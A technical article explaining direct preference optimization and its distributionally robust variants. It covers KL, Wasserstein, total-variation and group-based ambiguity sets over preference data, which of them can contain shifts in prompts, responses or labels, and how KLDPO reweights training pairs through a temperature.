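# Distributionally robust direct preference optimization over ambiguity sets of preference data

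## Direct preference optimization and the worst-case objective

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a large language model on comparisons. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a person or another model preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high reward.

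Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over the training comparisons. That is a sensible target if the model's eventual users ask the same kinds of questions and have the same tastes as the people who produced the training data, but often they don't. Distributionally robust DPO instead minimizes the worst case, which is the largest average loss under any data distribution within a chosen distance of the training data.

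### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

The process usually starts with a model that has already been trained on good example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x, this model generates two responses, y₁ and y₂, and a labeller picks the one they prefer. The prompt, the two responses and the label form a preference pair. Below, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one.

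To get from choices to a loss, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward r(x, y), which nobody observes, and that the labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred over the other, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

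Suppose for a moment that someone did know the reward. RLHF then looks for a policy π, which is just a language model viewed as a rule giving each response a probability π(y | x). The policy should earn high reward without straying far from a fixed reference policy π_ref, normally the supervised model itself:

maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)).

Here E is the average over prompts from the data and responses from π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another (its formula comes later in this section), and β > 0 controls how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty mainly because a learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was learned from, and because the policy could otherwise collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

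This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into the minimization of the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. The reward term can then go inside the logarithm, if one defines a new policy

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses y, makes the probabilities add up to one. For each prompt the quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The first is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is π_r itself. The formula also makes the role of β concrete. A reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 2.7 when β is 0.1, and by only about 1.2 when β is 0.5.

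Z(x) is the obstacle to using this directly, because it runs over every response the model could possibly write. The trick in DPO is to solve the same formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Z(x) term is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, so the term cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that language models can compute. Putting the model in training, π_θ with parameters θ, in the place of the unknown π_r gives the log-ratio gap

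h = log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

and the margin m = βh. The modelled probability of the recorded label is σ(m), and maximum likelihood yields the DPO loss of a pair:

ℓ = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

Training needs no separate reward model and no sampling of new responses. The reward is implicit, equal to β times the log-ratio of the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to a response.

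### A batch of four pairs

Four pairs with margins 2, 0.5, 0 and −1.5 are enough to follow most of the arithmetic of robust DPO.

| Margin m | Probability of the recorded label, σ(m) | DPO loss | Gradient weight, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.82 |

The average loss is 0.75. At margin 2, the model's implicit reward clearly favors the response labeled as preferred. At margin 0, it does not separate the two responses. At margin −1.5, either the model ranks the responses incorrectly or the label is wrong, and the loss does not distinguish between these two cases.

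The final column comes from the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)].

A step against this gradient makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and is scaled by σ(−m). (The derivation in the appendix of the DPO paper swaps the two responses at the start and ends with σ(m). The formula in the main text, given here, is correct.) The pair with m = −1.5 has almost seven times the weight of the pair with m = 2, and about 45% of the total weight in the batch. Ordinary DPO therefore already gives more weight to the pairs it gets wrong, and Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. Any reweighting that a robust method adds comes on top of this weighting.

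Because β is small, a small margin can reflect a large change from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2 means h = 20, so the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million, relative to the reference. This is less extreme than it sounds for long responses, whose probabilities are products over hundreds of tokens. When training starts from the reference policy, every margin is exactly 0 and every loss is 0.69. The batch above comes from later in training, after the model has learned some pairs better than others.

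### Three factors of the data distribution

Preference data come from a process with three stages, and the probability of a complete data point is a product with one factor for each:

P(x, y₁, y₂, label) = P(x) · P(y₁, y₂ | x) · P(label | x, y₁, y₂).

The first factor is the prompt distribution, the second is the response distribution, and the third is the label distribution. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) draw prompts from an initial distribution, generate the two responses independently from the supervised model, and sample the label from the Bradley-Terry model.

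Each factor can change without the others. Users may start asking about medication when the training prompts were mostly about cooking, a newer model may write the responses, or different people may judge them. Xu and colleagues illustrate the last case with a user who feels stressed at work and asks for advice. One response is sympathetic and the other practical. If the training population prefers sympathy and the later users prefer practical help, the labels can reverse even if the prompts and responses stay the same.

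Reversing a label turns the margin m into −m, so the loss for a pair at margin 2 rises from 0.13 to 2.13. A shift in the mix of familiar prompts changes how often each existing pair occurs, but not its loss. New prompts add losses that do not appear in the training data.

Robust methods differ in which factors they allow to vary. Xu and colleagues let the product of all the factors vary as a whole. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, let the prompts and labels vary separately but hold the response distribution fixed, reasoning that a dataset collected in advance has fixed response pairs. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) varies only the probability that one response beats the other for each prompt and pair of responses.

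### The worst-case objective

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is the general theory of making decisions when the probability distribution behind the data is itself uncertain. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place it between two older approaches. Stochastic programming trusts one distribution completely and minimizes the average loss under it. Classical robust optimization drops probabilities altogether and guards against the single worst outcome, which often makes its decisions too cautious to be practical. DRO keeps the averages but takes the worst one over a set of distributions. Applied to DPO, it gives

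min over θ of max over P with D(P, P̂) ≤ ρ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from P.

Here z is a data point, and P̂ is the training distribution, which gives each of the n observed pairs probability 1/n. D measures how far P is from P̂. The distributions that satisfy the constraint form the ambiguity set, a ball of radius ρ around P̂. The inner maximization depends on θ, so the worst-case distribution can change during training.

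With ρ = 0 the ball contains only P̂ and the objective is ordinary DPO, with an average loss of 0.75 on the four pairs. Now put half of the probability on the pair at margin −1.5 and a sixth on each of the others. The average rises to 1.07, and a ball large enough to contain this distribution has a worst case at least that bad. With all of the probability on that one pair, the figure is 1.70. (At the very first step of training, by contrast, the size of the ball makes no difference to the loss. While the model still equals the reference policy, every conceivable pair has a loss of 0.69, and so does every average.)

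### Two ways of measuring distance

The KL divergence between two data distributions is

KL(P ‖ P̂) = Σ P(z) · log(P(z) / P̂(z)),

with the sum over all data points z. In words, it is the average, under P, of the logarithm of how many times more probable P makes a data point than P̂ does. The half-and-sixths distribution above has a KL divergence of 0.14 from the uniform one, and the distribution with everything on a single pair has log 4, about 1.39. The order of the arguments matters, since KL(P ‖ P̂) and KL(P̂ ‖ P) generally differ. If P gives any probability to a data point that has none under P̂, the divergence is infinite. A KL ball around a finite dataset therefore holds only reweightings of the pairs already in it.

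The KL ball uses the same divergence as the β penalty in RLHF, but applies it to two distributions over preference data rather than to two policies, which are distributions over responses.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to travel. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, suggest picturing one pile of sand that has to take the shape of another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. To make this precise one needs a ground metric d(z, z′), a distance between single data points. Then

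W_p(P, P̂) = min over γ of (E[d(z, z′)^p])^(1/p),

where γ is a transport plan, a joint distribution of pairs (z, z′) whose first component follows P and whose second follows P̂. The exponent p is at least 1, and with p = 1 the formula is simply the average distance travelled under the cheapest plan.

In the four-pair example, suppose the ground metric assigns distance 1 to reversing a label and a larger distance to any other change to a pair. Reversing the label of the pair at margin 2 moves a quarter of the probability a distance of 1, so the new distribution lies at W₁ = 0.25 from the old one. The average loss rises from 0.75 to 1.25. The KL divergence for the same change is infinite, because the reversed pair does not occur in the batch. A Wasserstein ball can include such pairs, but it requires a definition of distance between prompts and between responses, and its radius has no meaning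 without one.

Kuhn and colleagues include the p-th root in the definition, as above, while Xu and colleagues leave it out, so radii from the two papers are directly comparable only when p = 1. For p = 2, a radius of 0.01 without the root is equivalent to a radius of 0.1 with it.

Xu and colleagues call DPO with a KL ball KLDPO and DPO with a Wasserstein ball WDPO. Both require an inner maximization over distributions, which nobody can search one by one, so practical training depends on replacing it with something simpler. KLDPO uses weights on the existing pairs, and WDPO uses a dual problem.

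### Origins

Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Balls around observed data came much later, with work by Aharon Ben-Tal and others in 2013, and Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn were among those who extended Wasserstein balls to continuous data in 2018. In supervised learning, *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) used DRO against hidden subpopulations and unknown changes in the inputs, and proved that robustness sometimes slows convergence. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) minimized the worst loss over known groups, which on large networks helped only with stronger regularization. Ramesh and colleagues brought the group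 approach to DPO in May 2024. Their method, as Xu and colleagues describe it, computes a DPO loss on each of several preference datasets and minimizes the worst weighted sum of those losses. In July 2024, Wu, Xie and colleagues applied DRO to noisy preference data in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* and also interpreted β as a robustness parameter. Their method, Dr. DPO, presented at ICLR in 2025, uses a KL ball but in effect picks the most favourable distribution in it, although they describe it as a worst case. Xu and colleagues followed in February 2025 with KLDPO and WDPO, which address shifts in preferences, and presented them at NeurIPS later that year. In March 2025, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović made both RLHF and DPO robust in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, mainly to handle unfamiliar prompts. They measured distance by total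 variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, however far it moves.

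## Which shifts in preference data a ball can contain

A worst-case objective protects a model only against the distributions in its ambiguity set. Someone who wants a robust model should therefore first say which change they expect, then check whether the set contains it. The choice of distance determines which distributions count as nearby, and several common distances produce a set that covers less than the phrase "a ball around the data" suggests.

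Besides new prompts, responses from a newer model and different annotators, changes in people's preferences and in the mix of user groups also come up often. If people change their minds after data collection ends, the label distribution changes. A different mix of user groups can change the distributions of prompts, responses and labels, since groups ask different questions and judge the answers differently.

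### Balls that only reweight the data

The support of a distribution is the set of data points that have positive probability under it. P is absolutely continuous with respect to P̂ if every data point with zero probability under P̂ also has zero probability under P. For a finite dataset, this means that P can give positive probability only to pairs in the dataset.

KL belongs to a family of distances called φ-divergences, which have the form

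D(P, P̂) = Σ P̂(z) · φ(P(z) / P̂(z)),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. KL uses φ(s) = s log s − s + 1, the Pearson chi-squared divergence uses (s − 1)², and total variation uses ½|s − 1|. The formula needs an extra rule for points that have no probability under P̂. In the general definition that Kuhn and colleagues give, such a point adds P(z) times the slope that φ approaches as s grows. For Pearson chi-squared, as for KL, that slope is infinite, so a ball around the dataset can only reweight its pairs.

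Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, write the worst case over such a ball in terms of one weight rᵢ for each of the n data points:

maximize (1/n) Σ rᵢℓᵢ, subject to rᵢ ≥ 0, (1/n) Σ rᵢ = 1 and (1/n) Σ φ(rᵢ) ≤ ρ.

In this problem, no distribution in the ball can add a prompt or change a response, and none can reverse a label if each pair occurs only once. With several labels per pair, the data can contain both preferences. For example, if two of three annotators preferred one response and the third preferred the other, a distribution in the ball can give the third annotator's label more weight.

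### The ball around the population

The balls discussed so far are centred on the dataset, but Xu and colleagues also define one around the population, the distribution that generated the data. Labels can change within this ball because the Bradley-Terry model gives both labels of a pair nonzero probability. When the rewards of two responses differ by 2, 88% of labels favour the better response. Raising the other label's share from 12% to 50% on all such pairs gives a KL divergence of 0.43, and swapping the two shares gives 1.52.

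The population ball can also contain new responses, since a language model gives every string some probability, but their KL divergence is large because it adds up over tokens. If a newer model differs from the old one by only 0.05 per token, the total divergence for two 200-token responses is 20.

Training uses the dataset, so it matters how closely the two balls correspond. In a large sample, about 12% of the pairs described above carry the minority label, and giving them more weight raises the average loss much as relabelling similar pairs would. The two balls can therefore have similar worst-case losses, even though the ball around the dataset contains no relabelled pairs. How similar the losses are depends on how well the data represent the dissenting view. If the sample has only four pairs from people who want blunt advice, giving those pairs more weight poorly approximates a population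 of such people.

### Total variation

For total variation the limiting slope is ½, so the divergence stays finite when new data points are added. A general total-variation ball of radius 0.25 lets a quarter of the probability move anywhere. On the batch of four pairs, reweighting alone can raise the average loss from 0.75 to 1.14, by moving the weight of the easiest pair to the hardest. Reversing the label at margin 2 instead, as in the Wasserstein example, gives 1.25. If any pair may enter, the worst case is limited only by the largest loss that a pair could have. Total variation has no ground metric, so adding a page of gibberish labelled as the preferred answer uses no more of the radius than adding a slightly reworded question, which makes the general ball a poor guide for training.

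Mandal and colleagues avoid the problem because they define total variation through the ratio of the two distributions, as they do for the other φ-divergences. Their algorithms reweight the examples in each minibatch and add no new ones. "Robust in total variation" can therefore mean two very different things, depending on which definition a method implements.

### A group that grows from 5% to 50%

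Reweighting does cover a change in the mix of users, provided that all of them are already in the data. Suppose a group supplies 5% of the pairs and later makes up half of the users, with no change in what its members ask or prefer. Each of its pairs becomes 10 times as probable, and each of the others about half as probable. The KL cost is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.95) ≈ 0.83.

So a KL ball of radius 0.83 contains the shift. But the divergence does not depend on who wrote which pair. A distribution spread evenly over a fraction a of the pairs has a KL divergence of ln(1/a), which is about 0.82 when a is 0.44. The ball that covers the growing group therefore also contains the distribution spread evenly over the hardest 44% of the pairs. The same holds for any other 44%, and with 1,000 pairs there are more than 10^290 ways to choose them.

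Changing the divergence changes the form of the problem but does not remove it. Each row below uses the smallest ball that contains the shift from 5% to 50%.

| Divergence | Radius needed | Smallest share of pairs that can carry all the weight | Most weight on one pair in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.83 | 44% | 19% |
| Pearson chi-squared | 4.26 | 19% | 7% |
| Total variation | 0.45 | 55% | 45% |

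A total variation ball is the most exposed to a single bad pair, which could be a labelling error. A chi-squared ball protects better against one extreme pair but lets the worst-case distribution concentrate on a fifth of the data.

Guarding against so many unexpected shifts makes the model perform worse on likely distributions in order to do better on ones that may never occur. Sagawa and colleagues warn that divergence balls can produce overly pessimistic models for this reason. Hu and colleagues found another consequence when the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. The worst case then only moves weight from right answers to wrong ones, so the worst error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate. In a KL ball of radius 0.1, an ordinary error rate of 10% becomes 26% at worst, and 20% becomes about 40%. A model with a lower ordinary error rate therefore also has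 a lower worst-case error rate, until the worst-case rate reaches 100%.

Preference accuracy, the share of pairs that a model ranks as the annotators did, is a measure of this kind. Choosing among trained models by their worst-case accuracy over a divergence ball selects the same model as choosing by ordinary accuracy. Hu and colleagues extend the result to training with the logistic loss, which DPO also uses. If the training distribution is fully known and the model can represent any function, robust training produces a classifier whose predictions are optimal for the unshifted training distribution. Real training meets neither condition, and a DPO model's margins affect what it writes as well as how it ranks pairs, so robust DPO may still be useful. But the theorem shows that minimizing a worst-case loss need not change any decision. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to how freely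 the set lets the distribution shift, and propose assuming some structure in the shift.

### Letting only the prompts change

One such assumption is that people will ask new things but judge answers as before. Mandal and colleagues set out to handle this shift, but only the second stage of their robust RLHF is limited to it. In that stage, prompts come from the worst distribution in the ball, the current policy writes the responses, and the learned reward model scores them, so only the prompt distribution shifts within the ball. The earlier stage, which fits the reward model, uses a ball over whole examples, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, so a contested judgement can gain weight as easily as an unusual question. DPO has no separate policy stage, so the prompt-only version does not carry over to it directly.

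One could still define a prompt-only ball for DPO by fixing the distribution of responses and labels for each prompt and varying how often the prompt occurs. With a φ-divergence and a dataset in which every prompt occurs once, this is equivalent to a ball over whole examples, because a weight on the prompt is a weight on its only pair. The restriction matters when several pairs share a prompt. If nine comparisons for a prompt agree with the majority view and one does not, a ball over whole examples can raise the weight of the one that disagrees, while a prompt-only ball has to raise or lower all ten together.

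### Mixtures of known groups

If the expected change is a new mix of groups, and each pair's group is known, the set can say so directly. It then consists of all mixtures of the groups' distributions,

{Σ_g α_g P_g : α_g ≥ 0, Σ_g α_g = 1}.

The average loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the maximum over mixtures is the loss of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues used this set for image and text classifiers, building on earlier work, including a paper by Hu and colleagues. In one of their datasets, 56 of the 4,795 training examples are pictures of waterbirds on land. A KL ball would need a radius of 4.45 to contain a test set of only these pictures, and a ball that large also contains every other choice of 56 training pictures. If the groups are instead defined by bird type and background, the maximum is taken over four group losses.

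*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to DPO. (Its abbreviation, GRPO, also names an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.) Its group-robust DPO keeps one weight per group. At each step it draws a pair and multiplies the weight of that pair's group by an exponential of the loss, with a correction so that small groups are not underweighted because they appear less often. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and takes a gradient step on the pair, scaled by its group's new weight. Groups that have accumulated high losses come to dominate the updates.

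Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name or index to the prompt, which lets the model give each group the answer it prefers. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer one response and a group of 5% prefers the other. Without group information, the model has the same margin for both groups. Ordinary DPO settles at a margin of 2.94, where the majority's loss is 0.05 and the minority's is 3.00. Minimizing the larger of the two losses gives a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69 for both groups, so the robust model learns nothing from this pair. With the group in the prompt, both losses can approach zero.

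The deployed system must then know which group a user belongs to. Sagawa and colleagues instead assume that groups are known during training but not during deployment. Even with the group in the prompt, robust weighting can still help a group with little data or difficult examples. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no significant advantage when the groups are balanced and about equally hard. The set also does not contain groups missing from the data or changes within a group.

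### Bounding groups, prompts and labels separately

Jian and Yang add changes within groups. Their set has three levels, each with its own radius. At the top, the group proportions can move by a total variation of at most ρ^ω from those in the training data. Within each group, the prompt distribution can move a limited Wasserstein distance, which in practice means small changes to the vectors that represent the prompts inside the model. For each prompt and pair of responses, at most a fraction ρ^S of the label probability can go to the other response. A distribution in the set has the form

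Q = Σ_g ω_g Q_g, with Q_g = (shifted prompts) · (original responses given prompts) · (shifted labels).

Because the inner levels use Wasserstein distances, the set contains distributions with altered prompts and reversed labels, even when each pair appears only once in the dataset. It cannot contain distributions with a newer model's responses to the old prompts. When the prompt and label radii are zero, only the group proportions can change, so the set is a bounded version of the group mixtures above.

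Within each group the set is *rectangular*, meaning that any permitted prompt distribution can be paired with any permitted label distribution. This makes the worst case much easier to compute, because one can find the worst label distribution for each prompt and pair of responses, then the worst prompt distribution given those labels, and finally the worst mix of groups.

A ball over whole examples limits the total shift, so a larger shift toward unusual prompts leaves less room for reversed labels. A rectangular set limits each shift separately, so all of them can reach their limits together. It includes the case of a new audience that asks the strangest permitted questions and also disagrees as much as permitted on every answer. If those changes rarely coincide, training sacrifices performance for protection the model doesn't need.

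Separate limits on each pair also exclude shifts concentrated on a few pairs. In the batch of four pairs, if 10% of the label probability can flip in each pair, the average loss rises from 0.75 to 0.81. If the 10% applies to the batch as a whole, the worst case puts all the flipped probability on the pair with margin 2, and the average loss reaches 0.95. Limits on each pair therefore suit scattered disagreement, but they poorly describe a population that has reversed its view on one subject and agrees with the training data on the rest.

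A structured set can also miss the shift it was built for. Jian and Yang tested a change in group proportions from 40, 25, 15, 10, 7 and 3% to equal shares. The total variation distance between the two is about 0.32, but the largest group radius in their search was 0.2, so the tested distribution lies outside every group-level set they considered. Their full method still raised average preference accuracy under this shift from 81.8% to 84.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, but this gain cannot be explained by the set containing the test distribution. The groups were clusters that an algorithm found among the prompts and responses, not groups of people.

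### Matching shifts to sets

The table assumes a dataset in which each pair occurs once. "KL or chi-squared" also covers total variation in its reweighting form.

| Expected shift | KL or chi-squared ball | General total-variation ball | Wasserstein ball | Mixtures of known groups | Three-level set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on new subjects | No | Yes, up to a share ρ | If the ground metric puts them close enough | No | Only small changes to existing prompts |
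| Responses from a newer model | No | Yes, up to a share ρ | If the ground metric puts them close enough | No | No |
| Other annotators, whose views the data partly include | Only by upweighting pairs that reflect those views | Yes, up to a share ρ | Yes, at the cost of reversing labels | Only if their pairs form a known group | Yes, up to ρ^S for each pair |
| Another mix of groups in the data | Yes, if the radius is large enough | Yes, if the radius is large enough | Yes, if the radius is large enough | Yes, any mix | Yes, up to ρ^ω |
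| Opinions that changed after collection | No | Yes, up to a share ρ | Yes, at the cost of reversing labels | No | Yes, up to ρ^S for each pair |

One can check a set against label shifts in advance by asking people from the intended audience to judge a few hundred of the training pairs again and counting how many labels they reverse. They will reverse some labels even without a shift, because people in the same population disagree. If the Bradley-Terry model gives the better response an 88% chance of being preferred, two independent annotators from the same population will disagree on 21% of pairs. Only a reversal rate above this baseline is evidence of a different population.

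### Do these balls stand for cultural change?

Xu and colleagues motivate KLDPO and WDPO by noting that preferences differ between regions and demographic groups and change with cultural trends. They assume no group labels and treat the data as a single mixture of different preferences. KLDPO can only reweight preferences already in that mixture. If people from a region supplied 5% of the pairs, a deployment only to that region lies at a KL distance of ln 20, or about 3.0. At 0.1% of the pairs, the distance is 6.9. If the region supplied none, and nobody else in the data has similar preferences, no ball of finite radius contains that deployment. The same is true of a trend that began after the data was collected.

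WDPO's ball can also contain shifts that reverse preference labels, but a general-purpose ground metric doesn't distinguish reversals typical of one culture from other reversals. The ball therefore contains reversals on questions about arithmetic as well as on questions about family obligations.

Enlarging the set until it surely contains the cultural change can make training useless. Suppose the set contains both the training distribution and the same distribution with every label reversed. For any pair, the losses before and after the reversal add up to at least 2 · 0.69, so the larger of the two average losses is at least 0.69. The reference policy already achieves 0.69 on every distribution, so it is optimal and training cannot improve the worst-case loss. Robust DPO can hedge against partial disagreement, but it cannot make one model suit two audiences that disagree about everything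 unless the model can tell them apart.

Known groups come closest to representing a demographic shift, because the demographics are specified in advance. Ramesh and colleagues tested their approach on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model, using a squared loss in place of the DPO loss. The robust version improved both loss and accuracy for the worst-off country compared with the same loss without group weights. This is evidence about real differences between countries, but in simplified form, because the preferred response was always the answer that most people in a country chose and the rejected one was a random other option. The data therefore left out disagreement within each country. The set also covers only these five countries, so a sixth would be outside it.

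## Training against a KL ball by reweighting pairs

A KL ball around the training data contains only reweightings of the existing pairs, so its worst case is a set of n nonnegative weights, one per pair, that sum to one. These weights have to be recomputed after every model update, but finding them only requires a search over a single number, the temperature τ. KLDPO avoids even that search by fixing τ in advance.

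### The dual problem

Write ℓᵢ for the loss of pair i. For any τ > 0, define a tilted distribution that favours pairs with high losses:

P_τ(i) = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / (nZ), where Z = (1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/τ).

Now take any other reweighting P of the data. Writing out its KL divergence from P_τ and rearranging gives

E_P[ℓ] = τ · KL(P ‖ P̂) + τ log Z − τ · KL(P ‖ P_τ).

If P lies in the ball, the first term is at most τρ. The last term can only lower the total, because a KL divergence is never negative. So the average loss under P is at most τρ + τ log Z, whatever the value of τ. The bound is exact when P is P_τ itself and P_τ lies on the edge of the ball. As τ falls from infinity towards zero, the KL divergence of P_τ from the data rises continuously from 0 towards log n (assuming that one pair has the highest loss), so for any radius below log n some τ puts it exactly on the edge. Therefore

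max over P with KL(P ‖ P̂) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ] = inf over τ > 0 of {τρ + τ log E[exp(ℓ/τ)]},

with the expectation on the right taken over the training data. The right-hand side is the dual of the original problem. It has one unknown instead of n, and the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/τ) at the best τ. This is the same calculation that gave the best policy in the derivation of DPO, with the loss in place of the reward and τ in place of β.

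When the radius is log n or more, the worst case puts all the weight on the pair with the highest loss, and the formula approaches that pair's loss as τ goes to zero. For a batch of 64 pairs, this requires a radius of at least 4.16. Xu and colleagues, who derive the dual with Lagrange multipliers, set this case aside as unrealistic.

In the introduction's batch of four pairs, with margins 2, 0.5, 0 and −1.5, putting half of the weight on the hardest pair gave an average loss of 1.07. The worst case for the same radius, 0.14, has τ ≈ 1.17 and a loss of 1.08, so that reweighting was nearly the worst possible.

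### What the weights do to the DPO loss

The DPO loss of a pair is −log σ(m), so exp(ℓ/τ) is simply σ(m)^(−1/τ). The gradient of the robust loss multiplies this by the weight σ(−m) that DPO already applies. Apart from normalization, the total weight on a pair is

σ(m)^(−1/τ) · σ(−m).

The two factors vary over different ranges of the margin. For pairs that the model ranks correctly, DPO's own weight σ(−m) falls from 0.12 at margin 2 to 0.007 at margin 5. For badly wrong pairs it levels off just below 1, so a pair at margin −6 gets hardly more weight than one at −4. The robust factor is nearly flat for correctly ranked pairs but grows like e^(|m|/τ) for wrong ones. At τ = 0.5, it is about 53 times larger at margin −6 than at −4.

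At τ = 1 the product is exactly e^(−m), the weight that the classification method AdaBoost gives its training examples. The product has no upper bound, although the normalized robust weights cannot exceed one. A mislabelled pair can therefore receive most of the weight if the model ranks its two responses correctly.

### The four pairs at three temperatures

At τ = 0.5 the exponent −1/τ is −2, and σ(m)^(−2) equals 1.29, 2.58, 4.00 and 30.05 for the four pairs. Dividing each value by their sum, 37.92, gives weights of about 3%, 7%, 11% and 79%. The table compares these weights with those at a larger and a smaller temperature. The last column includes DPO's own factor σ(−m).

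| τ | Weights at margins 2, 0.5, 0, −1.5 | Weighted loss | Implied radius | Hardest pair's share of the total gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (ordinary DPO) | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.75 | 0 | 45% |
| 2 | 18%, 21%, 23%, 38% | 0.94 | 0.05 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 3%, 7%, 11%, 79% | 1.46 | 0.67 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 0.04%, 0.2%, 0.6%, 99% | 1.69 | 1.33 | Over 99% |

At τ = 0.2 the other three pairs have almost no influence on the update. The implied radius of 1.33 is close to the maximum for four pairs, log 4 ≈ 1.39.

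### A fixed temperature does not fix the radius

With τ fixed, there is no longer a ball. The identity above shows that the tilted distribution P_τ maximizes

E_P[ℓ] − τ · KL(P ‖ P̂)

over all reweightings, and that the maximum is τ log Z. This is a penalized problem, in which a distribution can move as far from the data as it likes but pays τ for each unit of KL divergence. The distance it ends up moving is the implied radius:

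ρ(τ) = KL(P_τ ‖ P̂) = E_{P_τ}[ℓ]/τ − log Z.

Setting the derivative of the dual with respect to the temperature to zero also gives this formula. Sahu and Wells (2026) write out that derivative for a proof in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*. For the four pairs at τ = 0.5, the formula gives 1.458/0.5 − 2.249 ≈ 0.67.

The implied radius changes during training because it depends on the losses. At the first step every loss is 0.69, so the weights are equal and the radius is zero. If the four margins are a tenth of the values above a little later, the weights at τ = 0.5 are 21%, 24%, 25% and 30%, and the radius is 0.008. If the margins later reach twice the values above (4, 1, 0 and −3), the hardest pair gets 98% of the weight and the radius is 1.29. When the spread of the losses is small compared with τ, the radius is roughly their variance divided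 by 2τ², so doubling the spread quadruples the radius.

A KLDPO run therefore starts out as ordinary DPO and becomes more robust as the losses separate. If the model eventually fits every training pair well, all the losses approach zero and the radius shrinks again. Readers can't tell from τ = 0.5 alone how large a shift a model was trained against, though logging ρ(τ) during training would be easy. The spread of the losses also depends on β, so the same τ can correspond to quite different radii in two experiments.

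Keeping the radius fixed instead would require searching for the right τ at each step. The search takes little compute, since ρ(τ) falls as τ rises and the losses are already available. Someone with a particular shift in mind, such as a group growing from 5% to 50% of users, would probably prefer this version because its radius has a direct meaning.

### KLDPO step by step

As Xu and colleagues describe it, each training step goes roughly as follows:

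1. Draw a batch of pairs and divide it among the workers, the processors that train the model in parallel. The effective batch size was 64 for GPT-2 and 128 for the larger Llama models.
2. On each worker, compute the log-probabilities of both responses under the trained model and the reference policy, then the margin and the ordinary DPO loss of each pair.
3. Collect the losses from all workers, so that every worker has the full list. This operation is called an all-gather.
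4. Give each pair a weight proportional to exp((ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)/τ), where ℓ̄ is the average loss of the batch.
5. Take a gradient step on the weighted sum of the losses.

KLDPO requires little more computation than DPO. The workers exchange one number per pair, and the model needs no additional backward pass. WDPO needs a second gradient computation, and Xu and colleagues used only KLDPO to train their 8-billion-parameter model when computing resources ran short.

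The stated reason for the all-gather is to get a less noisy ℓ̄, since a single worker may hold only a few pairs. But subtracting ℓ̄ multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The workers need to share the sum used for rescaling instead. Suppose one worker has the pairs at margins 2 and 0.5, another has those at 0 and −1.5, and each rescales its own weights. At τ = 0.5 the overall weights become 17%, 33%, 6% and 44%, so the pair at margin 0.5 gets more than five times the weight of the harder pair at margin 0. If each worker has only one pair and rescales separately, all pairs get the same weight and the method reduces to ordinary DPO.

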